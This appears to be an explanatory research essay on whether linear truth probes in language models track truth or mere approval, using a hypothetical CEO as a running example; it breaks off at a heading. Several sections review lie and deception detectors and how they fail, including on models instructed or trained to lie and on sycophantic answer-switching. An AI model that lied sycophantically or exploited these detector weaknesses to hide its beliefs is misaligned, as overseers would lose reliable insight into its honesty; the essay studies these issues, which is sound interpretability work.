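| "Marsh is a bad CEO." | (0, −2) | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| "Marsh lost 31% of her staff in a year." (true) | (1.2, −2) | 0 | 0.50 |
| "Marsh earned her shareholders 40% a year." (false) | (−1, 2) | 0.2 | 0.55 |

The activations for "good CEO" and "bad CEO" contain nothing about truth, but the probe still scores one as fairly likely to be true and the other as fairly likely to be false. The gap of 0.54 between the scores comes entirely from approval. Comparing the scores doesn't reveal this, because they add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should.

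If the weight on approval were 0, the probe would give both sentences 0.5. High accuracy on factual sentences doesn't rule out that real probes give approval some weight, so this has to be tested.

### What a score of 0.5 can mean

A probe returns 0.5 when the weighted sum is zero, whether or not the sentence has a truth value. Many different activations have that sum. In the example, they include (0, 0), where the model represents nothing about truth or approval, and (1.2, −2), the activation for the true but damaging sentence about Marsh's staff. With 4,096 numbers in an activation, there are far more ways for the terms to cancel out.

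A score of 0.5 could therefore reflect conflicting evidence about what caused Marsh's returns, a borderline case such as the executive with a lead of 0.3 points, or an executive who doesn't appear in the model's training data.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* improves on this by using two quantities, the model's support for a sentence and its support for the sentence's negation. The sentence counts as true if its own support reaches a threshold, false if its negation's support does, and "neither" if both fall short. But "neither" describes the information the model has about the sentence. "Exactly 40 people left in March 2022" would be labeled "neither" if the model had no information about it, even though the sentence is either true or false.

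Another option is to train a separate probe to detect whether a question can be answered at all. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses such probes to find questions that lack necessary information and to decide when a model should ask for clarification. The probe identified when to ask far more precisely than chance, and almost as well as a system that had the true labels, but asking did not improve the final results. "Is Marsh a good CEO?" arguably lacks information too, since it doesn't specify a standard. A flag from such a probe would be more informative than a truth score of 0.5.

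A probe may score an unfamiliar sentence far from 0.5, because an activation unlike any in the training data can lie far along the truth direction for reasons unrelated to truth. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on corrupted versions of statements. Poulis and colleagues cite it, along with their own results, as evidence that probes are more fragile than researchers had assumed.

### Why calibration on facts doesn't carry over

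A probe is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the sentences it scores at 0.8 are true. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple factual statements were calibrated on certain question-answering tasks. They could check this because those questions have recorded answers.

To check the probe's calibration on executives, we would first have to decide what counts as a correct answer. Suppose the probe gives "is a good CEO" a score of 0.8 for each of 100 executives. An investor might agree about 75 of them and a union representative about 40. The probe would be close to calibrated by the investor's standard but badly overconfident by the union representative's.

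The number also depends on how the researcher fitted the probe. If a boundary perfectly separates the true training sentences from the false ones, logistic regression can always reduce its error by making every weight larger, so the size of the weights depends on when training stops and whether the researcher penalizes large weights. Doubling the weights in the example raises the score for "Marsh is a good CEO" from 0.77 to 0.92 without changing which sentences score above 0.5 or how they rank.

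Even a well-calibrated score isn't necessarily the model's own degree of confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give the example of a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on his uncle, but they aren't what his uncle believes. Training likewise adjusts a probe so that its outputs match the labels, regardless of how the model uses that information.

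Levinstein and Herrmann require more than accuracy: following a proposal by Harding, they say the activation pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use the pattern, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong. Marks and Tegmark's experiment, in which adding a truth direction changed a model's labels for Spanish translations, bears on whether the model uses the pattern. A similar experiment on evaluative claims could show that a direction affects the model's output about executives, but not that the direction represents truth.

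### Why contrast-consistent search favours a verdict

Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, so it might look better suited to evaluations. A researcher could train it on "Is Marsh a good CEO? Yes" and "Is Marsh a good CEO? No" without deciding which is correct. But its training objective favours confident answers. When the probabilities for "Yes" and "No" add up to 1, the consistency term is zero and the loss is just the square of the smaller probability:

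| Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

An even split between the two probabilities gives a loss 25 times as large as 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping the probabilities doesn't change the loss, so a confident verdict on Marsh lowers it in either direction.

This is deliberate. Both *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) and *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) say the confidence term is meant to stop a probe from answering 0.5 to everything. But Levinstein and Herrmann point out that it also rewards a probe for moving from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01, whatever the model's actual confidence. They conclude that the method can at best recover which answer a model accepts, not how strongly. The standard loss for logistic regression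 doesn't have this flaw. If 60% of the training sentences with a given activation are true, the loss for that activation is lowest when the probe outputs 0.6.

A trained probe can still return 0.5. Suppose the "Yes" and "No" versions have such similar activations that the probe must give both the same probability q. The loss is then (2q − 1)² + q², which is lowest at q = 0.4, where it equals 0.20. Burns and colleagues compute the final answer by averaging the probability of "Yes" with 1 minus the probability of "No", which gives (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5. But the probe can reduce the loss by using any systematic difference it can detect between the two versions, such as tone. In the two-number example, scores of 0.77 and 0.23 have a loss of 0.05, and doubling the weights reduces it to 0.007.

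### "Not a good CEO" and "a bad CEO"

A claim and its negation are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. "Marsh is a good CEO" and "Marsh is not a good CEO" are contradictories. "Marsh is a bad CEO" is only a contrary of "Marsh is a good CEO", because the two can't both be true by the same standard, but both are false if she is average.

| By a fixed standard, the executive is | "Good CEO" | "Not a good CEO" | "Bad CEO" |
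|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | True | False | False |
| Average | False | True | False |
| Weak | False | True | True |

The standard has to stay the same throughout. If "good" refers to shareholder return and "bad" to staff retention, Marsh is both.

The consistency term in contrast-consistent search penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, so it assumes that one of the two answers is right, not just that they can't both be right. That assumption holds for datasets in which every review is labeled either positive or negative. But for an average executive, who is neither good nor bad, a sensible probe would give 0.1 to both "She is a good CEO" and "She is a bad CEO". The loss would be (0.1 − 0.9)² + 0.1² = 0.65, more than twice the loss of 0.25 for answering 0.5 to both.

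Sadiekh and colleagues use two kinds of sentence pairs. In some, one sentence is the other with "not" inserted. In others, the sentences take opposing views without being strict negations, as in "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". The sentence about effective leaders is about as close as the published tests come to "she is a good CEO", although it describes a group rather than one person.

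They also measure how far the model contradicts itself. They multiply the probabilities of "Yes" after the two sentences, do the same for "No", and add the products. In one of their examples, the probabilities of "Yes" are 0.85 and 0.88, and the result of 0.77 indicates a strong contradiction. But the measure also treats rejecting both sentences as a contradiction. For the average executive, with 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No" after each of "good CEO" and "bad CEO", it gives 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, which is higher than in their contradictory example, even though it is coherent to judge someone neither good nor bad.

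The probes separated harmless claims from harmful ones with moderate success. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, accuracy reached 62.5% in about half of the layers and 75% in just over a quarter. It's hard to tell whether the probes were tracking truth. The harmless claim "Women are effective leaders in many fields" is more complimentary, more socially acceptable and better supported by evidence than its harmful counterpart, and a direction that tracked any one of these properties could separate the two.

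For claims about executives, adding "not" is a better test than switching to "bad", but it can still miss the problem. If the approval number in the example responds only to the word "good", "Marsh is not a good CEO" will also score 0.77, and the total of 1.54 will reveal the problem. If the number instead reflects the attitude expressed by the whole sentence, it might become −2. The probe would then return 0.23 and appear to handle negation correctly, even though it still measures only approval.

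### Early probes and the word "not"

In an early and influential study, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that truth probes could fail on negation. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were small neural networks trained on sentences about subjects such as animals and companies. They applied these probes to LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model, and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun," made from "The earth orbits the sun."

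When the sentences were negated, accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41% on the scientific facts, depending on the layer, and from 72–77% to 43–56% on the company facts. Guessing would get about half right. A probe that ignored "not" would get roughly 18% of the negated scientific facts right, so these probes were responding to the word, but too weakly. Adding the original sentences and the negated sentences from the other topic to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–63%.

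Their results for contrast-consistent search were no better. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible because the method is scored on the better of its two possible labelings. The training loss was very low, but the probe had mostly learned to detect "not". In the last layer, its average score was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it, although only about half of each group was true.

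Levinstein and Herrmann think the underlying problem goes beyond negation. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences they can label, which excludes several that Levinstein and Herrmann list, including "Barry Bonds is the best baseball player of all time." Among the sentences that remain, truth coincides with many other properties. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the shorter version of their paper, lists some that a probe might have learned instead of truth, such as "true and commonly believed" and "true and socially acceptable to assert".

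Logical consistency can't rule out these alternatives. For any sentence x and any property P, such as being commonly believed, a coherent set of probabilities satisfies

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1.

A probe that measured "true and commonly believed" could therefore pass the consistency test just as well as one that measured truth.

### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained on ordinary sentences might fail on negated ones, and proposed a repair. They approximate the activation for a statement as

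a = μ + τt_G + τpt_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is +1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for one with "not". The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for ordinary sentences and the opposite way for sentences with "not".

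For ordinary sentences, the average true activation minus the average false one is 2(t_G + t_P), so a difference-of-means probe trained only on these points along t_G + t_P. For negated sentences, the same subtraction gives 2(t_G − t_P). Whether the probe ranks negated sentences correctly depends on whether these two arrows point in broadly the same direction, and so on the sign of

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

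If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still works on negated sentences. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance on them, and if t_P is longer, it tends to label true negated sentences false and false ones true.

The fix is to include negated sentences in training and estimate t_G separately. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 across ordinary and negated sentences together. Because negated sentences need a slightly different cut-off, the classifier also uses a direction that distinguishes them from ordinary ones. It averaged 93.9% accuracy on topics left out of training, about the same as logistic regression at 94.6%. On answers that the model gave in role-play, for example as an estate agent asked about termites, it averaged 93.8% against 79% for logistic regression. The role-play figures cover the 104 of 208 answers that one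 author had judged to be clear lies or clearly truthful.

Later work suggests that the failure depends on both the model and the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on ordinary city sentences in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On negated city sentences, the AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so the probes ranked almost every true statement below the false ones. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%, which fits the formula. The shares were roughly equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and t_G had the larger share by the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing.

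That doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, since they used layers near the end of LLaMA 30b. Bao and colleagues attribute more of the failure to the model. In their tests, probes trained on ordinary sentences generalized to negated ones on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low threshold, but the trend suggests that the original failure was partly a limitation of older models.

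Handling negation better doesn't show how a probe should treat evaluative words such as "good". In Bürger and colleagues' equation, the truth value τ is always +1 or −1. The training data contain no sentences with τ = 0, the value someone might want to give "Marsh is a good CEO" if they think it is neither true nor false. The equation also has no term for approval, and Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of statement may reveal further directions.

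### A lie detector tested on opinions

In *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Levy (2024) examined how a related kind of probe responds to opinions. Levy trained a linear probe on Mistral-7B's activations, recorded while the model was prompted to be honest or dishonest about simple facts. The probe scored each token of the model's answers from 0 for dishonest to 1 for honest, and Levy described a low score as triggering the detector.

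The detector usually did well at classifying the model's text when the model was asked for a fact or a lie about something like the Eiffel Tower. But it also triggered on fiction and on correct answers to unfamiliar problems. An arithmetic problem about spending 3 of 10 dollars and the same problem about "qubiots" got noticeably different scores. Levy suggested that the detector was responding to anything other than the recall of facts.

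Levy also tested whether opinions would trigger the detector, since a model that talks about its favourite colour might appear dishonest. Opinions mostly didn't trigger it. Levy tentatively suggests that the model may produce the opinions most common on the internet, which would resemble recalling a fact. The detector did trigger quite consistently when the model said "I don't have personal preferences" or equivocated about whether saving money is better than spending it.

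Negation could also explain these results. The detector also triggered on correct negative answers to questions like "Can dogs breathe underwater?", and on "No" but not "Yes" as a reply to "Do you like dogs?" The model's statement about having no preferences contains "don't", and its equivocal answer about money contains "not necessarily". We can't tell from the study whether the detector was responding to the absence of an opinion or to the negation.

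There are other reasons not to apply the result directly to Marsh. GPT-4 wrote the test prompts, and the sets were small, with 20 prompts each for fiction and factual writing. The detector scored answers as Mistral generated them, whereas a truth probe usually reads a sentence someone else supplies. And a high score was supposed to indicate honesty, but an investor who calls Marsh a good CEO and a union representative who calls her a bad one can both be honest.

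The pattern also varied between models. In Wizard-Vicuna 7B, most opinions again did not trigger the detector, but some factual answers did, including a correct statement of the speed of light. In Phi-3, neither fiction nor reasoning had much effect. When Levy added fiction to the training data as an example of honest text, a logistic regression probe stopped treating fiction as dishonest but still triggered on reasoning and code. Adding evaluations to a training set might likewise fix the scores for those evaluations but not for other unfamiliar sentences.

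Newer detectors have not solved this problem. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) cites Levy's study and Levinstein and Herrmann's as evidence that probes learn accidental patterns in their training data. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports tests of four detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 models instructed to lie. All four did better on more capable models, but those that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models specially trained to lie. AISI concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

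## How well probes carry over between facts, arithmetic and moral claims

A language model can recall that Paris is in France because its training texts repeat the fact many times. It is unlikely to have memorised "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", so it has to calculate intermediate results to check the equation. Judging "Marsh is a good CEO" could require both recall and calculation. The model would need to recall her shareholders' returns and staff turnover, compare each with figures for similar companies, settle on a standard and combine the results. Its training texts may also contradict each other, since an investors' newsletter and a union bulletin would describe her five years as CEO very differently.

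There seems to be no published work that traces how a model forms a judgement such as "She is a good CEO". If most articles about an executive call her "respected", the model could associate her with that word without comparing any figures. Experiments on recall would then be the better guide to how a probe treats the sentence. If the model instead works the judgement out, experiments on arithmetic and counting are more relevant.

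### Counting cities and checking sums

Poulis and colleagues designed nine tasks to compare recall with calculation. Each contains between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them true.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." |
| One negated fact | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| Two facts | A sentence that places both Paris in France and Dortmund in Germany |
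| Counting over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." |
| Counting over five cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." |
| Counting over six cities, two countries | A sentence stating that, of six listed cities, exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece |
| One operation | "37 + 15 = 52." |
| Two operations | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." |
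| Three operations | "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13." |

The false sums are off by at most 10, so they aren't obviously wrong. All six city tasks use the same knowledge of where cities are, so poor results are hard to explain by gaps in that knowledge.

Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe for each task at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes for single facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, while those for arithmetic became accurate only much later in the model. Probes for counting over five or six cities also improved late, but those for two cities followed the same pattern as single facts. The researchers think the model takes a shortcut with two cities, because "exactly 2" of two cities just means both of them. The shortcut no longer works with three cities. AUROC fell from about 1.0 for two cities to about 0.8 for five, and most of that drop came with the third city.

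The transfer results come from layer 25. A probe trained on single facts worked well on negated facts and pairs of facts, but much worse on the longer counting tasks. Even a probe trained on two-city counting scored only 0.57 on five-city counting, while one trained on five-city counting scored 0.82. So the activations contained information about the right answer, but mostly not along the direction the two-city probe used.

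Arithmetic showed the same pattern. The one-operation probe did worse on problems with two operations and worse still on those with three, and the two-operation probe stayed below 0.65 on problems with three. Yet the one-operation probe averaged 0.96 on the first three city tasks, so in these results the number of steps mattered more than the subject.

The harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that length could explain part of the effect. They found the same limit in all four models they tested, but the largest has about 9 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model.

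Judging Marsh by a mix of returns and retention takes two comparisons and a weighted sum, at least as many steps as counting three cities. Even if a model of this size worked out the verdict, a probe trained on city locations might well miss it. The probe would have a better chance with a famous executive whose reputation the model can recall, but it would then be detecting her reputation rather than a verdict the model had worked out.

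Even a small change to a comparison can make a probe fail. Garg looked at Marks and Tegmark's results for probes trained on sentences like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and tested on the same kind of sentence with "smaller". The probe for the 13-billion-parameter model got 7% right, reversing nearly every verdict as if "smaller" still meant "larger". The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model got 55% right. Anyone comparing Marsh with her rival Dunn should therefore check that a probe treats "better CEO than" and "worse CEO than" as opposites.

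### Asking the model whether a statement is correct

Most of these experiments give the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also tried putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For recalled facts, the truth direction learned with the question was almost at right angles to the one learned without it (a cosine similarity near 0). Rewording the question changed the direction only slightly.

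Some of this change comes from the extra words in the prompt. Replacing the question with "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright." also moved the direction, though by less. But only real questions improved transfer. With a question in the prompt, the one-operation arithmetic probe reached an average AUROC of 1.0 on the first three city tasks, and the two-operation probe reached 0.96. Transfer to the longer counting tasks remained poor.

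A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer. In the chat-format tests of *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the probe for Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance between layers 24 and 30 and worked only at deeper layers, so the study used layer 56. Anyone scoring "Marsh is a good CEO" inside a question or a chat should first test the probe on known facts in the same format.

### Predicting whether the model's own answer is right

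Another group of studies lets the model answer a question and trains a probe to predict whether the answer is correct. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) did this with seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology, simple arithmetic and mathematical word problems. It used three models with up to 8 billion parameters, and another language model graded the answers.

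Probes carried over among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not to or from the biology and mathematics sets. The cosine similarity between probes for different datasets was mostly below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better. When the researchers limited each probe to a few of the numbers in an activation, probes for different tasks mostly used different numbers.

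Training on a mixture of datasets didn't solve the problem. Probes trained on six of the datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly, and a more complex probe with 16 specialised parts did no better. Azizian and colleagues also tried setting the threshold for accepting an answer so that a probe would accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unfamiliar task. With the strictest method, probes accepted 9% of wrong answers on average, but they accepted only 24% of correct ones.

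An older study had more encouraging results with mixtures of datasets. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Its accuracy was 82% on new TruthfulQA items but averaged only 54% across eight other datasets, where asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 63%. When they trained on more than 40 datasets, accuracy on unfamiliar tasks rose to about 70%, which still leaves many errors. An average of only ten examples per dataset was enough for good results. Variety evidently helps, and the six datasets in the later study may not have been varied enough.

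Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several "geometries of truth" that can't be reconciled. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) supports this with a comparison of directions for school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. Most cosine similarities were below 0.17 in absolute value, and none was above 0.31.

Two random directions in a space with 3,584 dimensions, the number in one of Azizian and colleagues' models, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. A value of 0.3 is therefore much higher than expected by chance, even though the angle between the directions is large. But the probes' failures to transfer don't depend on how one measures angles.

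### Five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to explain why some studies find a general truth direction and others don't. They assembled five kinds of statement:

| Kind | Example of a true item |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
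| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four kinds, half true and half false, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. The false statements take several forms so that the word "not" doesn't reliably mark a statement as false. For example, one is that Peter Pan cannot fly, and another is that Captain America's real name is Tony Stark. The ethical items come from ETHICS, an existing collection of everyday moral scenarios.

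The main tests used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For the first four kinds of statement, a user asks for a fact and the assistant replies with the statement. Each probe is a logistic regression on the average activation across the assistant's words at layer 33. Each had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on, and probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the other four. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B.

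The probes failed on two kinds of lying. One was sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. To collect examples, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions without any context, then repeated each question with an introduction from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. They paired each lie with the model's reply to the same question when the same expert favoured the model's original answer. The model switched on only 8.5% of questions.

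For the second kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted true statements as lies in this case because the user expects false ones. On both kinds of lying, probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each of them as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists, even though a probe trained on one dataset may not find it. They propose that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work for all kinds of statement to ones that work for only one. To support this, they removed the information that identifies true statements of one kind and retrained the probes. The new probes still worked on their own kind but failed on some of the others, and which others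 depended on which information was removed. Good transfer between two kinds of statement therefore doesn't mean they share just one direction.

But the combined probe was trained on labelled examples of sycophantic lying, so its success there doesn't show that it transfers to anything new. The same approach would work for evaluations of executives only if someone had already labelled some of those evaluations true and others false.

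A model's training can also affect how well probes work on sycophantic lying. Probes trained on the first four kinds of statement scored 0.74 on it in the base versions of two Llama models, which were trained only to predict text. In the chat versions, which were trained further as assistants, the probes scored 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion one. A probe could also rate a claim about Marsh differently in the base and chat versions of a model, even if both were trained on the same articles about her.

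### Predicting which probes will transfer

To predict transfer, Ying and colleagues replaced ordinary cosine similarity with a version that takes the data into account. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, it is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. They call this the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. It gives little weight to parts of the activation that hardly change from one sentence to the next.

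Suppose one probe has weights (1, 1) and another has (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0, so they appear unrelated. But if the first number in the activation has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1 and the two vary independently, the new measure gives (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. The probes give the second number opposite weights, but this has little effect on how similar their outputs are because that number varies much less than the first.

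This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Ying and colleagues argue that earlier researchers found truth directions nearly at right angles partly because they used ordinary cosine similarity. The activations in Ying and colleagues' data vary mainly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 directions, and the remaining dimensions add noise to that measure.

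The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test sentences, since the formula divides the covariance of their weighted sums by the product of the sums' standard deviations. If a probe trained on definitions gives nearly the same scores to empirical statements as a probe trained on empirical statements, we would expect it to sort them almost as well. This makes the result less surprising, though still impressive.

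The formula also requires a probe trained on the target task. To predict how well a city probe would transfer to "she is a good CEO", we would need to train a second probe on labelled claims about CEOs, which we can't do without agreed labels.

### What the ethical statements test

Of the five sets, the ethical set is the most relevant to evaluative claims. It contains 4,000 short descriptions of actions, mostly in the first person, each labeled by whether the action is acceptable. "I told the jury the correct information" reports an action and makes no moral claim by itself. The report could be false even though the action it describes is acceptable.

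But according to an appendix, the user describes the action and the assistant replies either "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong." The probe reads the activations for the reply, which does make a moral claim.

Ying and colleagues don't say whether each action appears with both replies, and the interpretation depends on this. The table shows the four possible combinations, using their example and a contrasting action invented here.

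| Action | Reply | Is the reply correct? | Is the action acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I told the jury the correct information" | "This is not wrong." | Yes | Yes |
| "I told the jury the correct information" | "This is wrong." | No | Yes |
| "I told the jury a story I had made up" | "This is wrong." | Yes | No |
| "I told the jury a story I had made up" | "This is not wrong." | No | No |

If all four combinations are equally common, approval of the action can't explain the result. A probe that tracked only whether the action is acceptable would give the same score to a correct and an incorrect reply about the same action, so its AUROC would be 0.5. A probe that tracked only whether the reply sounds favourable would also get 0.5. To do better, a probe has to respond to whether the reply fits the action.

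But if every action came with the reply "This is not wrong," the reply would be correct exactly when the action was acceptable. A probe could then get a perfect score just by detecting approval of the action. Other ways of assigning one reply to each action could create similar shortcuts.

Ying and colleagues interpret the successful transfer as evidence that ethical truth shares directions with other kinds of truth. In their estimate of how the datasets overlap, directions common to three to six datasets had the largest shares. One of their examples is a group of directions shared by ethical, definitional and logical statements.

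The shared directions may instead represent correctness in a looser sense, such as whether most people would accept a reply. Most people would accept "This is wrong" as a reply to lying to a jury, just as they would accept "three" as the number of sides of a triangle. This explanation would work even if all four combinations were equally common. If they weren't, approval could also contribute, and there is some evidence that models represent something close to it. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) used ETHICS and two other moral datasets and found a direction in three models for the polarity of a moral judgement, separate from one for the style of moral reasoning.

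The fictional statements may be just as relevant to claims about executives. "Peter Pan can fly" is true only according to a story, yet probes trained on facts about the real world still worked well on such statements. Evidently a sentence doesn't have to be literally true of the world for a probe to score it as true. Similarly, a probe might score "Marsh is a good CEO" as true because it agrees with what the business press has written about her. A relativist could regard that as truth by one standard, but the score wouldn't show which standard.

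### Changing the model's answers

Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect what a model says. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a truth direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the difference in log probability between the correct and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The ratio of the two probabilities therefore rose by about 5% with the specific directions and fell by about 7% with the general one. When the model was already very confident in the correct answer, the specific directions raised the difference by about 0.10 and the general one lowered it by about 0.11. The specific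 directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general one made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

They conclude that a general direction may be good enough for monitoring a model, but reliably changing its answers requires specific directions. The effects are small, and all the questions were factual, which favored directions from factual datasets. The direction specific to sycophantic lying did even more harm than the general one. No one has shown with this method that a direction from the ethical set changes a model's moral verdicts or its verdicts on executives.

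### Harmful and harmless statements

Sadiekh and colleagues tested moral claims without training on labels by running contrast-consistent search on pairs of harmful and harmless claims, using 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. One dataset has 622 pairs, some made by rephrasing and some by adding "not". The other has 625 pairs made only by adding "not". The word appears in 53% of that dataset's harmful statements and 48% of its harmless ones, so it is a poor guide to which statements are harmful.

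The larger models separated the two kinds of statement in many layers, but the smaller ones rarely did. In models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, accuracy reached 62.5% in only 19% of layers and 75% in fewer than 2%. Models with further training on instructions or on detecting harmful content generally did better than those without it.

Contrast-consistent search can find a direction but can't determine which end of it is "true", so Sadiekh and colleagues also count it as strong separation when the harmful statement gets the high probability. A high accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the probe scored the harmless statement as true.

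They also measure whether the answers to the two statements fit together. If a probe gives "Yes" a high probability after the harmless statement, it should give "No" a similar one after the harmful statement. Their measure, polar consistency, is half the sum of two squared differences:

½{[p(harmless, Yes) − p(harmful, No)]² + [p(harmless, No) − p(harmful, Yes)]²}.

The result gets a minus sign if the probe assigns a higher probability to one statement when the answer is "Yes" and to the other when the answer is "No". In one of the paper's examples, the four probabilities are 0.92, 0.89, 0.08 and 0.11, and the result is about 0.001, close to the ideal of 0.

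A probe that always returned 0.5 would also score 0, so this score is combined with the contradiction index, which measures how far the model contradicts itself. In the larger models' layers with at least 75% accuracy, the median contradiction index was 0.41. A probe that always returned 0.5 would get 0.50, so even these layers were only modestly better.

In the larger models, replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" changed polar consistency by an average of 0.27 and the contradiction index by 0.32. Switching between rephrased and negated pairs changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. Sadiekh and colleagues take this as evidence that their measures detect real knowledge in the model. The results are good evidence that the probes respond to negation, but a probe that tracked social acceptability could produce them too, because adding "not" to an insult about a group changes whether it is acceptable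 to say as well as whether it is true.

### Wide agreement in the moral datasets

The moral experiments can label answers right or wrong because they use cases on which people broadly agree. Ying and colleagues describe the acceptable actions in their ethical set as behaviour "generally recognized as ethical". Few people would defend lying to a jury. Whatever moral truth is, the label for such a case probably matches the majority's opinion, the prevailing view in the model's training data, and the answer a polite assistant would give.

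This makes it possible to score a probe but, as with the city sentences, a high score doesn't show whether the probe tracks truth or wide agreement. Contested claims would be a better test of the difference, but they have no agreed answers to score against. *Persona Perspectives* (2026), for example, applies probes to disputed political and moral claims while the model plays a conservative or a liberal. It treats its expected results as hypotheses about what each side endorses, not as ground truth.

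Ratings of executives are more like these contested claims than like lying to a jury. The investor and the union representative accept the same figures but would label "Marsh is a good CEO" differently. Researchers could train one probe on investors' labels and another on union representatives', and each might predict its own group's new labels very well. The probes would give different results where the groups disagree, and their accuracy couldn't show which one was detecting truth.

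## Whose opinion the probe score reflects

If a probe trained on investors' labels and one trained on union representatives' labels score a claim differently, we at least know which group's labels each score is based on. A probe trained on statements about cities and arithmetic uses neither group's labels, so if it gives "Marsh is a good CEO" a score of 0.8, that score could have several sources.

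The probe score could reflect the model's own view, if it has one, the majority view in its training texts, or the view of the user, who may have made an opinion clear earlier in the conversation. If the model has been instructed to adopt a persona, the score may reflect what that character would think.

Suppose articles praising Marsh outnumber critical ones three to one. The user is a former employee who has just complained about her, and the model has been instructed to respond as a union representative.

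| Viewpoint | "Paris is in France" | "Marsh is a good CEO" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the training text | True | True |
| User | True | False |
| Persona | True | False |
| The model itself | True | Unknown |

All four viewpoints agree about Paris but may differ about Marsh. A researcher could vary one at a time, for example by removing the persona or having the user praise Marsh, and see whether the score changes. Nobody seems to have tried this with claims about executives, but similar experiments exist on political and moral claims.

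### Liberal and conservative personas

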